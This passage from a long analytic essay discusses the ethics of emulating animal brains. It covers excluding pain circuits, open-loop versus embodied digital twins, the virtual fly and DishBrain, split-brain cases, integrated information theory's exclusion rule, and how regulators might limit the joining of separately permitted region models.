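He also thinks researchers would owe an emulated animal more than pain relief. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary of the paper, includes questions about how to guarantee an emulation a good quality of life and when it is acceptable to end or restart one. He doesn't think small models are automatically safe either. CyberChild, a simulated infant, worried him even though it had only 21 neurons in each brain region, because its many connected regions made it more like a whole organism than some far larger simulations.

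People have already debated removing the capacity to suffer from farm animals. In 2009, the philosopher Adam Shriver argued that if factory farming continues, farmers should replace their livestock with animals engineered to suffer less. He relied on the distinction between sensing pain and minding it, and on evidence that the anterior cingulate cortex is responsible for the minding. Roger's case, published six years later, makes the anterior cingulate a less reliable target for such engineering.

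Critics object that these animals would still live in cramped conditions, which farmers would have less reason to improve. Some also think it is wrong to diminish an animal to fit a bad system. The philosopher Paul Thompson illustrates this with blind chickens, which seem to cope better with crowding than sighted ones. Many people feel that breeding chickens to be blind would be wrong even if the birds were less distressed.

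That objection has less force against a brain model, because an emulated cortex without an insula isn't a damaged version of an individual who would otherwise have lived a full life. But the worry about incentives applies to both animals and models. If a laboratory can label a model "pain-free", its staff may stop looking for signs of distress. Shriver's best argument is also weaker for emulation, because he compares his animals with livestock that farmers will raise anyway, whereas a laboratory can often choose not to build the model. His argument applies best when the model would replace an experiment on a live mouse.

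### Whether a mind without pleasure or pain matters

Even if leaving out these circuits removed all good and bad feelings, the model might still have other experiences. In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers imagines an extreme version of the Vulcans in *Star Trek*, who are conscious and pursue intellectual and moral goals but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. He thinks it would obviously be wrong to kill one to save an hour on your way to work, which supports his view that a conscious being can matter morally even if none of its experiences feels good or bad.

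One reply is that we can't help imagining the Vulcan as caring what happens. It's hard to picture someone devoted to a mathematical proof who is indifferent to whether they finish it, and if the Vulcan isn't indifferent, it may have valence. A sentientist can also explain why killing Vulcans seems wrong without granting that it harms them, since people who killed Vulcans for convenience might soon treat humans badly too.

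The philosopher Luke Roelofs accepts that the Vulcan matters morally but denies that every conscious being does. He argues that a being matters if it has conscious motivation, meaning experience that presents it with reasons to act. A Vulcan has this because it consciously cares about its goals, even if caring feels neither pleasant nor unpleasant. On his view, a being that only saw colours and wanted nothing would not matter morally.

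Roelofs's distinction is useful for brain models because an isolated visual cortex is much more like the being that only sees colours than like a Vulcan. It has no projects to interrupt, so the intuition that killing a Vulcan is monstrous gives little support to the idea that deleting such a model would wrong it. Chalmers could reply that consciousness itself gives the model some moral standing. But it's hard to say what treating it well would involve, since nothing that happens to it could please, hurt or frustrate it.

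The Vulcan case is a bigger problem for larger models. An emulation of most of the cortex might plan and pursue goals even if its makers had removed every circuit linked to emotion. Premise 2 might then be true, because the model couldn't suffer, but its makers could still wrong it by shutting it down or changing its goals.

### Research that would be lost

The circuits on the exclusion list are the ones researchers most need to understand to treat chronic pain. Van Strien and Hollmann describe several recent discoveries in mice. Silencing certain neurons in the amygdala made the animals behave as if pain bothered them less, although they could still detect it. Silencing neurons that run from the parabrachial complex to the amygdala relieved the extra sensitivity that follows an injury without changing ordinary responses to pain. An emulation could help researchers find more targets like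 these only if it included these circuits.

People in pain badly need better treatments. Long-term use of opioids can make people more sensitive to pain, and since 2022 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has discouraged doctors from starting them for common types of pain. To study why opioids stop working, researchers would need a simulation that includes the periaqueductal grey and the pathways below it.

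Depression research would suffer for the same reason. Chronic pain and depression cause similar changes in the brain and can make each other worse. The lateral habenula becomes more active in chronic pain, and van Strien and Hollmann call it essential to the depressive symptoms that often accompany the pain. The reward circuit is involved in depression, addiction and the relief people feel when pain stops. It also helps explain why an animal will work for food, so leaving it out would prevent much of the research on motivation, including any that might help align AI.

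Some research on pain could continue. Injury can make the spinal cord pass on stronger pain signals by weakening inhibition and strengthening synapses, and researchers could study this in a model of the spinal cord alone. This model would be easy to permit because none of the views in the table locates the experience of pain in the spinal cord. Researchers could also record neural activity in people with chronic pain, who can describe how they feel. But neither approach would show how the amygdala, the habenula and the reward circuit interact as pain becomes chronic.

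If emulations left out pain circuits, researchers would go on studying pain in live animals. They often study chronic pain by damaging a mouse's nerve and observing the animal for weeks, so a ban on emulating these circuits could prolong some of the most painful experiments in neuroscience.

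## Answering stimuli and acting in a world

A laboratory may be unsure whether its cortex model has experiences, or whether it has removed every circuit for suffering. It could still promise to use the model only in open loop, showing it chosen stimuli and recording its outputs without letting them affect later stimuli. Premise 3 relies partly on such promises. They help only if running a model this way makes experience or suffering less likely, and if someone can check that the laboratory keeps its promise.

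### One model run in four ways

The words "open" and "closed" don't capture all the differences between the things researchers could do with the digital twin of mouse visual cortex. Suppose the stimulus is a dark disc that grows on the screen, which mice tend to treat as a diving bird of prey.

In a single pass, a researcher clears the twin's memory, shows the twin one frame of a growing disc and reads the predicted activity of several thousand neurons. The prediction can reflect the disc's size and position, but not its growth.

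If the researcher plays the whole clip, the twin carries a state h from each frame to the next:

h_t = G(h_{t−1}, x_t, b_t)

r_t = R(h_t)

Here x is the video frame, b is the mouse's running speed and pupil measurements, and r is the predicted activity. The disc's growth can now affect the prediction. The recurrent stage has several memory cells that also receive one another's previous output, so the model contains a loop even though its predictions don't feed into anything. If a memory cell kept 90% of its contents at each frame, about 4% would remain after a second. Wang and colleagues trained the twin on stretches of 2.33 seconds, so training did little to make it retain information for longer.

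Researchers normally use the twin this way. This is open-loop because the disc keeps growing whatever the twin predicts. But if Lamme is right that visual experience is feedback within visual cortex, going from one frame to a video matters more than adding a body later.

A third option is to feed the predicted activity back in, so that r_{t−1} joins the inputs in the first equation. If the screen went blank, the model could then continue from its own earlier activity, a little like a dreaming brain. The twin has no input for neural activity, so researchers would have to add one and retrain it. OmniMouse already accepts past activity, so its users could feed its forecasts back in. Feedback removes one reason for thinking the twin is unlike a cortex, because silencing one predicted neuron could then change the later activity of all the others.

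The model's errors would also feed back into its input. Zanichelli and colleagues describe ZAPBench, a test in which a model receives ten seconds of activity from over 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and predicts the next 30 seconds, one step per second. If a model ran on its own forecasts and each step made the error 10% larger, 30 steps would multiply the error by about 17. Left running, the model could drift into activity that no animal has ever produced.

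Finally, researchers could put the twin in a virtual mouse. A camera at the mouse's eye would supply the frames, and an added program D, the decoder, would turn predicted activity into running and turning:

(x_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) = W(D(r_t))

W is the virtual body and its surroundings, including a record of where everything is. The disc is now a virtual hawk, which disappears if the mouse reaches shelter. The twin would probably predict badly here because it learned from mice whose heads were held still, but its weights would be unchanged. *The embodied brain* (2026) separates two loops in such models. One runs through the body, as when the position of a leg affects the next step, and the other through the surroundings, as when walking changes the view. A twin with a camera would have the second loop but very little of the first.

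It is less clear that the body would change anything inside the twin. Suppose a laboratory records every input the twin receives while it steers the virtual mouse, then clears its memory, disconnects the body and plays the recording back. The finished twin makes no random choices, so every number inside it will be the same in both runs. Yet the second run is open-loop, because the twin's outputs no longer affect its inputs. If experience depends only on what happens inside the model, either both runs contain the same experience or neither contains any. A rule that bans the first run and permits the second makes sense only if the body and the world are part of what makes an experience.

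### What moved the virtual fly

The best-known brain model with a body is Eon Systems' virtual fly from March 2026. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, announced it with the words "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company claims far less in its technical account, and much of the fly did not come from the connectome.

| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Wiring of the brain | Connectome with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses |
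| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | Software predictions of the chemical each neuron releases |
| Activity of single neurons | One simplified spiking model for all of them |
| Vision | A separate connectome-based model of 64 cell types, which hardly affects what the fly does |
| Link from brain to body | A handful of the fly's 1,000 or more descending neurons, with effects chosen by hand |
| Body | 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real fly |
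| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate walking flies |

Descending neurons carry commands out of the brain. In the virtual fly, two of them steer and another sets the forward speed, while a motor neuron called MN9 starts feeding. Eon compares these signals to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let you predict where the car will go without simulating the engine.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the engine produces most of what the viewer sees. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, turn commands into steps. Eon left them all out. A simple script that made the body groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research on brain emulation, adds that the body model could make even random signals look like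 behaviour. The missing nerve cord may also matter more than people once thought. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a 2026 map of the fly's nervous system that challenges the idea of centralised control.

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, made the same point by connecting a simulated worm brain to a virtual fly body. They sent readings from the body's 148 sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. They then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators in the fly's six legs, rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies. They never adjusted the worm's 302-neuron network. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs, and Brunton and colleagues call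 the model scientifically meaningless.

*The digital sphinx* also says that a randomly connected network would have done equally well, but it doesn't test one. Its reviewers asked for that comparison, and one pointed out that worms wriggle rhythmically, so the trained network may have used a real rhythm. Eon's fly needs the same control. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, says in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that nobody can tell whether the fly is more accurate than a random network, because Eon hasn't published the specifics. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agrees that it "is not a full blown copy of a fly".

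The connectome does contribute, though. Shiu used an earlier model of the same brain, without a body, to identify pathways involved in feeding and grooming, and the brain model still selects what the virtual fly does. The criticism is that little of the visible behaviour depends on it. This makes it hard to judge an emulation by its behaviour, as Birch proposes for complete emulations of insects and mice. A virtual fly might tend a wound because its brain model worked as a fly's brain does, or because somebody had trained a controller to do it. To tell which, an ethics board would need to see what the virtual fly did when its brain model was replaced by a random one.

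### Plans for mammals with virtual bodies

Mineault and colleagues propose embodied digital twins, which would predict an animal's brain activity and movements together. In their formal definition, which they take from Bostrom and Sandberg, a model that knows the state x of brain and body at time T₀ must predict it within a margin ε from then on:

|x̂(t) − x(t)| < ε for all t > T₀

The state can include neural activity, limb position and the connections that store the animal's memories. In their view, models that only forecast neural activity from past activity are "not sufficient" because such models leave out how behaviour changes what the animal senses next.

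Mineault and colleagues propose starting with an existing sensory twin, such as the one of mouse visual cortex. Developers would then train a model of brain and body on recordings of neural activity and behaviour, place it in a virtual animal and train it further in a virtual environment. The researchers expect exact predictions to fail over long periods, as weather forecasts do, so they also suggest an "embodied Turing test", in which a judge tries to tell virtual animals from real ones. The worm-driven fly is a good reason not to rely on that test alone.

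The further training matters more for welfare than the body does. A virtual mouse that learns to escape hawks needs some signal that marks being caught as bad. Bodies also give engineers a reason to add warnings of damage. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) recommends sensors for force, pressure and temperature that make robots pull away, and calls this "the equivalent of a pain response". A withdrawal reflex needn't hurt, but adding one is a step towards what should be left out under premise 2.

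Training in a body may also give a model a sense of itself. An animal that moves has to distinguish changes it caused from changes in the world, so learning to control a body may lead a network to represent that body as its own. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's view that a conscious system can't suffer if it lacks a self-model, lacks negative valence, or can recognise its self-model as only a model. The twin of visual cortex has no obvious self-model, but an embodied twin might acquire one.

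A model trained with a body in a virtual world would keep what it had learned after its makers removed the body. A laboratory could therefore train a model this way for a year, then use it only to answer stimuli, and comply fully with a rule that covers only current use.

### Whether experience needs a body

Enactivists hold that animals perceive by exploring their surroundings. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë argued in 2001 that seeing depends on practical knowledge of how sensations change with movement. You see a tilted plate as round partly because you know how its outline would change if you moved your head. A model that only receives videos has had no way to learn this, so on their account it doesn't see.

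Other researchers, including Antonio Damasio and Anil Seth, connect feelings with keeping the body alive. On this view, hunger and breathlessness are how an organism experiences the regulation of its energy and oxygen, so legs are much less important than the stomach and lungs. A model of the hypothalamus that kept a simulated temperature steady would come closer to what this view requires than Eon's fly, which has legs but largely lacks hunger. Neither would be conscious on Seth's stricter view that consciousness requires life.

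Paralysed people can remain conscious, which is the obvious difficulty for the idea that experience stops when action does. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with curare while they kept him breathing, and he remained conscious throughout. A stroke in the brainstem can leave people locked in, fully aware but able to move little more than their eyes. Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir in this state by blinking one eyelid. Dreamers also have experiences without acting.

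An enactivist can reply that all these people learned to perceive by moving. There is good evidence that such learning matters. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a carousel, where one kitten walked and its movements carried the other around in a basket. Both kittens in a pair saw much the same things, but the passive ones later guided their paws poorly by sight. The experiment shows that acting helps an animal learn to use its vision, but it does not show that the passive kittens saw nothing.

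This reply doesn't help the advocate of open-loop use. A faithful emulation of an adult mouse's cortex would copy wiring that developed as the mouse moved around, so it would meet a requirement for a history of action. If experience instead requires action now, Smith should have lost consciousness when he was paralysed. The advocate needs a requirement that paralysed people meet and an isolated cortex model doesn't. The best candidate is regulating a body, since Smith's heart was still beating and his brain was still receiving signals from it. But that requirement would support a rule against simulating hunger and breathlessness, rather than a rule against closed loops.

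Zanichelli and colleagues review a related dispute about whether an emulation needs a body to work properly and remain the same individual. People can lose limbs, or replace their cochleas with implants, without losing their memories. But long sensory deprivation disrupts brain function, and hormones constantly alter mood. Even if experience doesn't require a body, an emulation without one might be confused or unstable, which would be a reason to give it a body for the emulation's own sake.

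### Neurons that played Pong

A dish of living neurons has caused more public argument about sentience than most computer models. Brett Kagan and colleagues grew cortical cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a grid of electrodes, with about a million cells per grid according to *Playing Brains*. They connected the cells to a simple version of the video game Pong and called the system DishBrain. Electrical pulses told the cells where the ball was, and activity in another part of the grid moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable pulse when the paddle hit the ball and unpredictable stimulation when it missed.

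The 2022 paper *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* reports apparent learning within five minutes of play, but not in the control conditions. Further experiments indicated that the cells needed structured feedback about the results of their activity to improve over time.

Scientists had kept similar cultures on electrodes for years with little ethical debate. After DishBrain, *Playing Brains* examined the ethical challenges of "silicon sentience", and *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* used the system to discuss consciousness in living networks. Some of the reaction was to the word "sentience" in the DishBrain paper's title. Kagan and colleagues used it to mean that the cells responded adaptively to sensory input, which is a much weaker claim than that they had pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Other neuroscientists objected to the term in the same journal.

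DishBrain's cells were no more elaborate than those in earlier cultures, but the loop gave them something to learn from, and they changed as a result. Eon's fly, by contrast, has a more sophisticated body but doesn't learn. DishBrain's learning is still weak evidence of feeling, because ordinary software can also learn to play Pong. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares the cultures with such software.

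### Could anyone enforce an open-loop rule?

A twin's weights are the same whether a researcher plays it a clip or connects it to a virtual mouse. Inspecting the model can't show how people will run it, so a rule that limits twins to open-loop use has to govern what people do with them. Such a rule could still work, since laws on animal research also govern what people do to mice, but it would be harder to enforce because a laboratory can copy a model and send it to others, which it can't do with a mouse.

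This sort of control is soon lost once models and maps are released. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a public wiring diagram of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), hobbyists were running the whole network in Minecraft, Doom and Mario 64 within days. The source is a company newsletter that gives few details, so the claim needs better confirmation, but it isn't technically surprising.

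A laboratory could keep the weights on its own server and let outsiders submit only complete clips, clearing the model's memory after each one. A user could still close the loop by sending one frame, using the prediction to choose a second, sending both, using the new prediction to choose a third, and so on. The server would rebuild the memory from the beginning each time and reach the same state as in a continuous run. For a ten-second chase of 300 frames, it would process 45,150 frames, about 150 times as many as necessary, which is still feasible for a small model. Limiting the length of clips would work better, because resubmitting frames cannot make a run longer than the limit.

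Applied literally, the rule would also forbid too much. It would cover the search for the image that most excites a neuron, which is a closed loop and one of the most useful things researchers do with the twin. If they clear the model's memory between images, nothing carries over inside it, so exempting such loops would be sensible. The rule could then focus on models that carry a state through the loop, learn from it, or receive signals of damage or need. Regulators could check the last two conditions partly by inspecting the model and its training records, without watching every run.

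### Short runs, resets and counting

Sandberg suggests running an emulation too briefly for it to experience anything, but this works only if the run is very short. People usually become aware of an image within about a third of a second. One frame of the twin's video lasts a thirtieth of a second, which may be brief enough, but a ten-second clip is clearly too long. Clearing the memory between clips would stop distress from building up or turning into dread of the next clip, but it wouldn't lessen any distress felt during a clip.

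Short runs can also add up to a lot of time. Finding the most exciting image for each of the 75,909 recorded neurons in the MICrONS mouse, with 1,000 steps per neuron, would take about 76 million frames, or 29 days of simulated time. This is hardly a concern for today's twin. If a detailed emulation ran for as long and had a 1% chance of having experiences, the expected amount of experience would be about seven hours. Splitting the work into tiny runs reduces that figure only if each run is too short to contain an experience.

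It is unclear how many beings those runs would involve. *From cacophony to hierarchy* raises the same problem for chatbots, where one model might involve a separate moral patient for each active conversation or each persistent instance. For a cortex model, there might be a separate patient for each period between resets. Butlin and Lappas's list of unsolved questions includes how to count the systems at risk of suffering and whether destroying one would be comparable to killing an animal. If it would be, frequent resets intended as a precaution could also cause harm.

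Philosophers also disagree about whether repeating an identical run creates more experience. Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that it does. An ethics board can ask for a limit on total simulated time without settling this question, and laboratories already keep most of the records this would require because they pay for the computing.

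## Joining models that were permitted separately

Even if a laboratory follows every rule for running its model of visual cortex, someone else could connect a copy to a model of another region. Premise 3 therefore also relies on keeping region-level models apart. If regulators permit each model because it isn't a subject of experience on its own, people might combine permitted models into one that is.

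### What separate approvals leave open

Suppose a regulator permits any model whose chance of being a subject, s, is no higher than a threshold t. Approving models A and B establishes that

s(A) ≤ t and s(B) ≤ t

but puts no limit on s(A + B), the chance that the joined system is a subject. On Penfield and Jasper's view, for example, a model of the cortex or the upper brainstem alone has no experiences, but a model of both might.

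How much joining models raises the chance of sentience depends on the theory and on the size of the parts. If Merker is right, a brainstem model is already a candidate for sentience before a cortex is added. On global workspace and higher-order theories, no sensory area is a candidate alone, but the whole cortex is. In the earlier example, the imaginary person who favours the cortex put the chance of sentience at 7.5% for the visual cortex and 30% for the whole cortex. A modeller could build up from the visual cortex to the whole cortex one region at a time, and the Fugaku simulation already divides the mouse cortex into 86 regions.

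### Five ways to connect two models

Take a detailed spiking model of a mouse's visual cortex and another of the part of its thalamus that handles vision. Two laboratories could connect them more or less closely:

1. Shared files: the laboratories keep both models on one server, but neither model's activity affects the other's.
2. One-way feed: the thalamus model turns a video into spikes and sends them to the cortex model, which sends nothing back.
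3. Slow exchange: the cortex model also replies, but its signals take about a second to arrive.
4. Fast exchange: signals in both directions arrive after a few milliseconds, as they would in a mouse.
5. Joint training: the developers adjust both models together to reduce a single error.

If T and C are the states of the thalamus and cortex models, the exchange is

T(t) = F(T(t − 1), video, C(t − d))

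C(t) = G(C(t − 1), T(t − d))

where d is the delay on the link. In a one-way feed, the term C(t − d) is missing from the first equation.

The relevant delay is measured in simulated time. The Fugaku simulation runs about 32 times slower than real time, so for two models running at that speed, an internet delay of 100 milliseconds would amount to about 3 milliseconds of simulated time. If each program also pauses until the other's signals arrive, even a very slow connection is enough. Laboratories on different continents could therefore exchange signals quickly in simulated time.

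The table shows how closely the models would have to be connected to form a single candidate for consciousness. As before, every row except the one for integrated information theory assumes that the right program can be enough for experience.

| Theory | Visual cortex and thalamus | Parts for which joining matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Visual cortex is a candidate before any joining; a fast exchange might extend it to the thalamus | Separate models of two visual areas, with a fast exchange |
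| Global workspace | No connection is enough | Sensory areas and the prefrontal areas that broadcast, with a two-way exchange |
| Higher-order | No connection is enough | Visual cortex and a system that monitors it, perhaps with only a one-way feed |
| Integrated information, on brain-like hardware | A two-way exchange strong enough to make the whole more integrated than either part | Two areas at the back of the cortex |
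| Upper brainstem | No connection is enough | None, because the upper brainstem is a candidate alone |
| Brainstem and cortex together | No connection is enough | Whole cortex and upper brainstem, with a fast exchange |

These entries assume that each model does only what its region does in a mouse, but joint training makes that assumption less reliable. If developers trained the pair to steer a virtual animal, the two models might together develop something that works like a workspace, although neither region has one in a mouse.

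### Only the most integrated system counts

Integrated information theory gives the most exact account of when two parts become one. In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, Tononi and Koch (2015) measure a system's integration by finding the cut that makes the least difference to how its parts affect one another. The more difference this cut makes, the more integrated the system is. Two people in conversation form a slightly integrated system, but each brain is far more integrated than the pair.

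The theory's exclusion rule then settles who has experiences. Among systems that overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious. There are two experiences in the conversation and no third one belonging to the pair. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, write the condition for a system S to be conscious as

φ(S) > φ(S′) for every other system S′ that shares any units with S

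where φ is integration. To apply it, they find the set of units with the highest φ, set those units aside, and search the remainder for the next set.

Suppose a cortex model built in brain-like hardware has a φ of 5 and a thalamus model has a φ of 2. If the feed between them is one-way, the joined system has a φ of zero, because part of it can't be affected by the rest. If a weak two-way link raises the joined system's φ to 3, there are still two subjects, because the cortex within it has a higher φ. At 5.1, the joined system becomes the only subject. A small change in the link could therefore turn two subjects into one. This example ignores other ways of grouping the units.

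Albantakis and colleagues say that loops running from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back don't appear to contribute directly to experience. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) points out that the theory also implies that the software running on an ordinary computer makes no difference to whether the computer is conscious, so joining two programs there wouldn't either.

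The exclusion rule is one of the more disputed parts of the theory. *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* accepts for the sake of argument that experiences can't overlap, but objects that a physical mechanism might still contribute to more than one experience. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* sets out a rival theory that allows several consciousnesses in one system at different scales. Without exclusion, joining two models could add a third subject and leave the original two in place. Tononi's early version of the theory allowed something similar. In a simple model from *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), cutting the link between two hemispheres left two separate systems and a much weaker third one that included both.

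### Patients with a divided brain

The corpus callosum is a band of about 200 million fibres that joins the two halves of the cortex. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop seizures from spreading. Tononi and Koch predict that if the fibres gradually became less effective, one mind would at some point suddenly become two.

Early experiments seemed to show that the operation has this effect. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, and receives what the eyes see on the right. In *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) describe a patient called Joe who saw the word "Texas" on the left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but couldn't explain why. In another experiment, Joe guessed aloud a number shown only to his right hemisphere, while his left hand pointed up or down to correct the guesses.

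Other findings point towards a single mind. Patients behave normally in company and say they feel unchanged. They can report the presence and location of something anywhere in view, by speaking or with either hand. Many can't say whether two pictures on opposite sides match, yet they can tell whether two dots on opposite sides appear to move. de Haan and colleagues suggest that information may cross through structures below the cortex, that each hemisphere may have some control over both arms, or that one hemisphere may cue the other with tiny movements. They conclude that the evidence can't yet show whether these patients have one consciousness or two. They add that a single consciousness may be a problem for both global workspace theory and integrated information theory, because both imply that hemispheres without massive communication become separate subjects.

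A recent case suggests that a small part of the link can be enough to keep behaviour unified. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared three patients whose whole callosum had been cut with a man, BT, who still had about one centimetre at the back. That part mostly connects visual areas, so the researchers expected him to combine visual information across the hemispheres, but not information about touch or language. He passed every test, while the other three showed the usual disconnection. BT is only one patient, and his brain had almost six years to reorganise before the first tests. The tests also measured behaviour, so they can't show whether he has one stream of experience. But his results are a good reason to doubt that cutting most of a link leaves two separate systems.

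### Twins with linked brains

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami. Their family and doctors have reported that one can sense what the other sees, tastes or feels on her skin. Even so, hardly anyone doubts that they are two people. They have different personalities and preferences, argue with each other, and say "I" about themselves.

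What they share is much less clear. They might have one experience in common, or the bridge might carry signals that cause a separate, similar experience in each girl. The philosopher Tom Cochrane argues that they plausibly do share some experiences, but accepts that practical tests can't establish this directly. If he is right, the exclusion rule is wrong, because two subjects overlap. A defender of the rule can reply that the girls' experiences are similar but separate. Most of the evidence comes from family reports, journalism and documentaries, and published controlled tests are scarce.

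The twins show that a fast, living link through the thalamus needn't merge two subjects into one. This is only modestly reassuring about brain models, because each twin has a nearly complete brain. An isolated visual cortex and an isolated thalamus each lack most of what a brain has, and joining them could supply something missing from both.

### Adding one connection at a time

In the 1990s David Chalmers imagined replacing the neurons in someone's brain, one by one, with chips that do the same job. The person would behave normally throughout. If their experience disappeared, it would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade while they went on sincerely describing vivid colours. Chalmers found both implausible and concluded that experience would survive the replacement.

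The argument can also run in the direction of assembly. A modeller starts with hundreds of isolated models and adds connections one at a time until they form a complete mouse brain. These three claims can't all be true:

- The complete emulation is a subject.
- None of the isolated parts is a subject.
- No single connection turns a system that isn't a subject into one that is.

People who think consciousness requires life reject the first claim, as do supporters of integrated information theory if the emulation runs on an ordinary computer. Merker would reject the second claim if one of the parts was an upper brainstem, and Lamme might if one was a visual cortex with its feedback intact. If the emulation runs on brain-like hardware, integrated information theory conflicts with the third claim because it predicts a sudden change at some connection. A supporter of the global workspace could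 also reject the third claim by treating "subject" as a vague word like "heap", in which case there would be a range of borderline systems and no connection that anyone could identify as decisive.

In Chalmers's replacement argument, the person whose experience fades seems absurd because they behave normally but are badly wrong about their own experience. A half-assembled brain doesn't behave like a complete one, so it isn't absurd for experience to appear in it gradually, much as it may when someone wakes from an anaesthetic. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that the isolated parts were conscious all along, but it does show why a review board may never find an obvious point at which to stop joining them.

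### Joined tissue in the laboratory

Biologists already join brain parts that they have grown separately. An assembloid is a set of organoids, each resembling a different region, that grow connections to one another. In 2025 Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford reported fusing four organoids specifically to study pain. The assembloid imitated the pathway from sensory neurons through the spinal cord and thalamus to the cortex, and a chemical that causes pain in people set off activity along the whole pathway. This activity is very weak evidence that the assembloid felt anything, because it had no return pathway and was nothing like a whole brain.

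Cottier, in *Artificial Brains May Pose a Startling Ethical Dilemma*, describes how research could progress in steps from models of visual cortex to models of emotional circuits and then of networks for self-reflection. Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu proposed in 2021 that researchers make organoids only as complex as their study requires. That limit would apply as easily to a joined system as to a single organoid.

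Other teams have joined human tissue to living animals. Pașca and colleagues reported in 2022 that human cortical organoids transplanted into newborn rats had become part of circuits for sensation and motivation. Jgamadze, Lim and colleagues (2023) put organoids into the injured visual cortex of adult rats, where the human neurons responded to what the rats saw.

In September 2026 Pașca's team went much further, using mice bred to lack almost all of their cortex, which left a large cavity for human tissue, according to Stanford Report's *Researchers create advanced model for studying brain development, disorders* (2026). Cottier's *Transplanted human ‘mini brains’ mesh with mouse minds* reports that the team placed four organoids of about 100,000 neurons in each mouse, and that these grew to roughly four million neurons with axons reaching the spinal cord. According to NPR's *Mice with human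 brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026), the mice without a cortex moved well but did poorly on memory tests, while mice with the human tissue did better on memory and in interacting with other mice.

Accounts differ on how far the tissue and the mouse work as one brain. Stanford Report describes "working connections". Simon Schäfer, who studies organoids at the Technical University of Munich, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice* that the study documents integration anatomically "but not functionally". The human cells also did not form the cortex's normal layers. The better memory scores suggest that the tissue helps the mouse, but grafts can also help an animal by releasing substances that support its own neurons.

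The team took bioethical advice beforehand, and Stanford then set up an external committee. Pașca said at a briefing that the committee's ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and neuroscientists monitored the experiments over several years, looking for troubling changes in behaviour as well as poor welfare (Cara, 2026, *Scientists Grew More Human Brain Tissue in a Mouse Than Ever Before*). Schäfer adds that International Society for Stem Cell Research guidelines require extra review and continuing monitoring for such transplants.

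The researchers also ended the experiments when the human cells were about six months old. According to NPR, the cells had not yet formed a connection that researchers on human development regard as a hallmark of consciousness. Nita Farahany, a law professor on the committee, agreed with stopping then but wondered whether an animal that is developing such a connection already has different interests.

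Reviewers of brain models could copy two features of this arrangement. The committee assessed the whole animal, not just the organoid, and the researchers defined their stopping point by a particular connection rather than a number of neurons. Software is easier to control in one respect, because models don't connect on their own and somebody has to write the link.

### Why nobody will do this by accident soon

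Writing that link is hard because laboratories record from different animals, and a neuron in one mouse has no exact counterpart in another. A model of one mouse's thalamus therefore doesn't specify which neurons it should connect to in a model of another mouse's cortex.

The models also use different quantities, such as activity levels in the digital twin of mouse visual cortex, spikes in biophysical models and blood flow in TRIBE v2. The twin, TRIBE v2 and the Fugaku simulation all lack an input for spikes from another region.

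The models' different time steps are another obstacle. A biophysical model typically advances a tenth of a millisecond or less at a time, so it takes more than 300 steps for each frame of the twin's video. The twin can't take part in a fast exchange, because a signal could travel from thalamus to cortex and back within a single frame.

Developers could train another network to translate between two models, but the joined system might run smoothly without resembling any brain. In *The digital sphinx*, for example, a trained translator made a worm's brain appear to walk a fly's body. Shared file formats and models of several regions from the same animal would remove many of the obstacles to joining models, and scientists have good reasons to want both.

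### Rules that could cover assembly

Regulators could limit the connection between two models, for example by capping how much information passes through it. The cap would have to be set per simulated second, not per second of real time. If 10,000 neurons each send one bit per millisecond, they produce 10 megabits per simulated second, but at the Fugaku simulation's speed that is only about 0.3 megabits per second of network traffic, less than a typical video call. BT's case suggests that a small part of a link can serve the same function as the whole link. A global workspace may also broadcast very little at a time, so a narrow connection might be enough to complete one. A cap as low as the information rate of human speech, roughly 40 bits per second, would be easier to defend, but it would rule out most useful research on how regions interact.

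Another option is to list forbidden or restricted combinations. Listing every combination would be unmanageable, since 86 regions can form 3,655 pairs and 102,340 groups of three. A short list could work if each entry covered every system containing the named parts. For example, one entry could cover any model with both a working upper brainstem and a cortex. Inspectors could check models against the list fairly easily. However, the disagreements behind the earlier table of what a model may contain would also apply to the list, and it would miss a jointly trained model that had learned to perform the function of a region it lacked.

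Reviewing each joining would be more flexible, but it would work only if reviewers judged the whole combined model. Suppose a board approves any connection that adds no more than one percentage point to the chance that the model is a subject of experience. A project that starts at 1% could reach 30% after 29 approvals without anyone breaking a rule.

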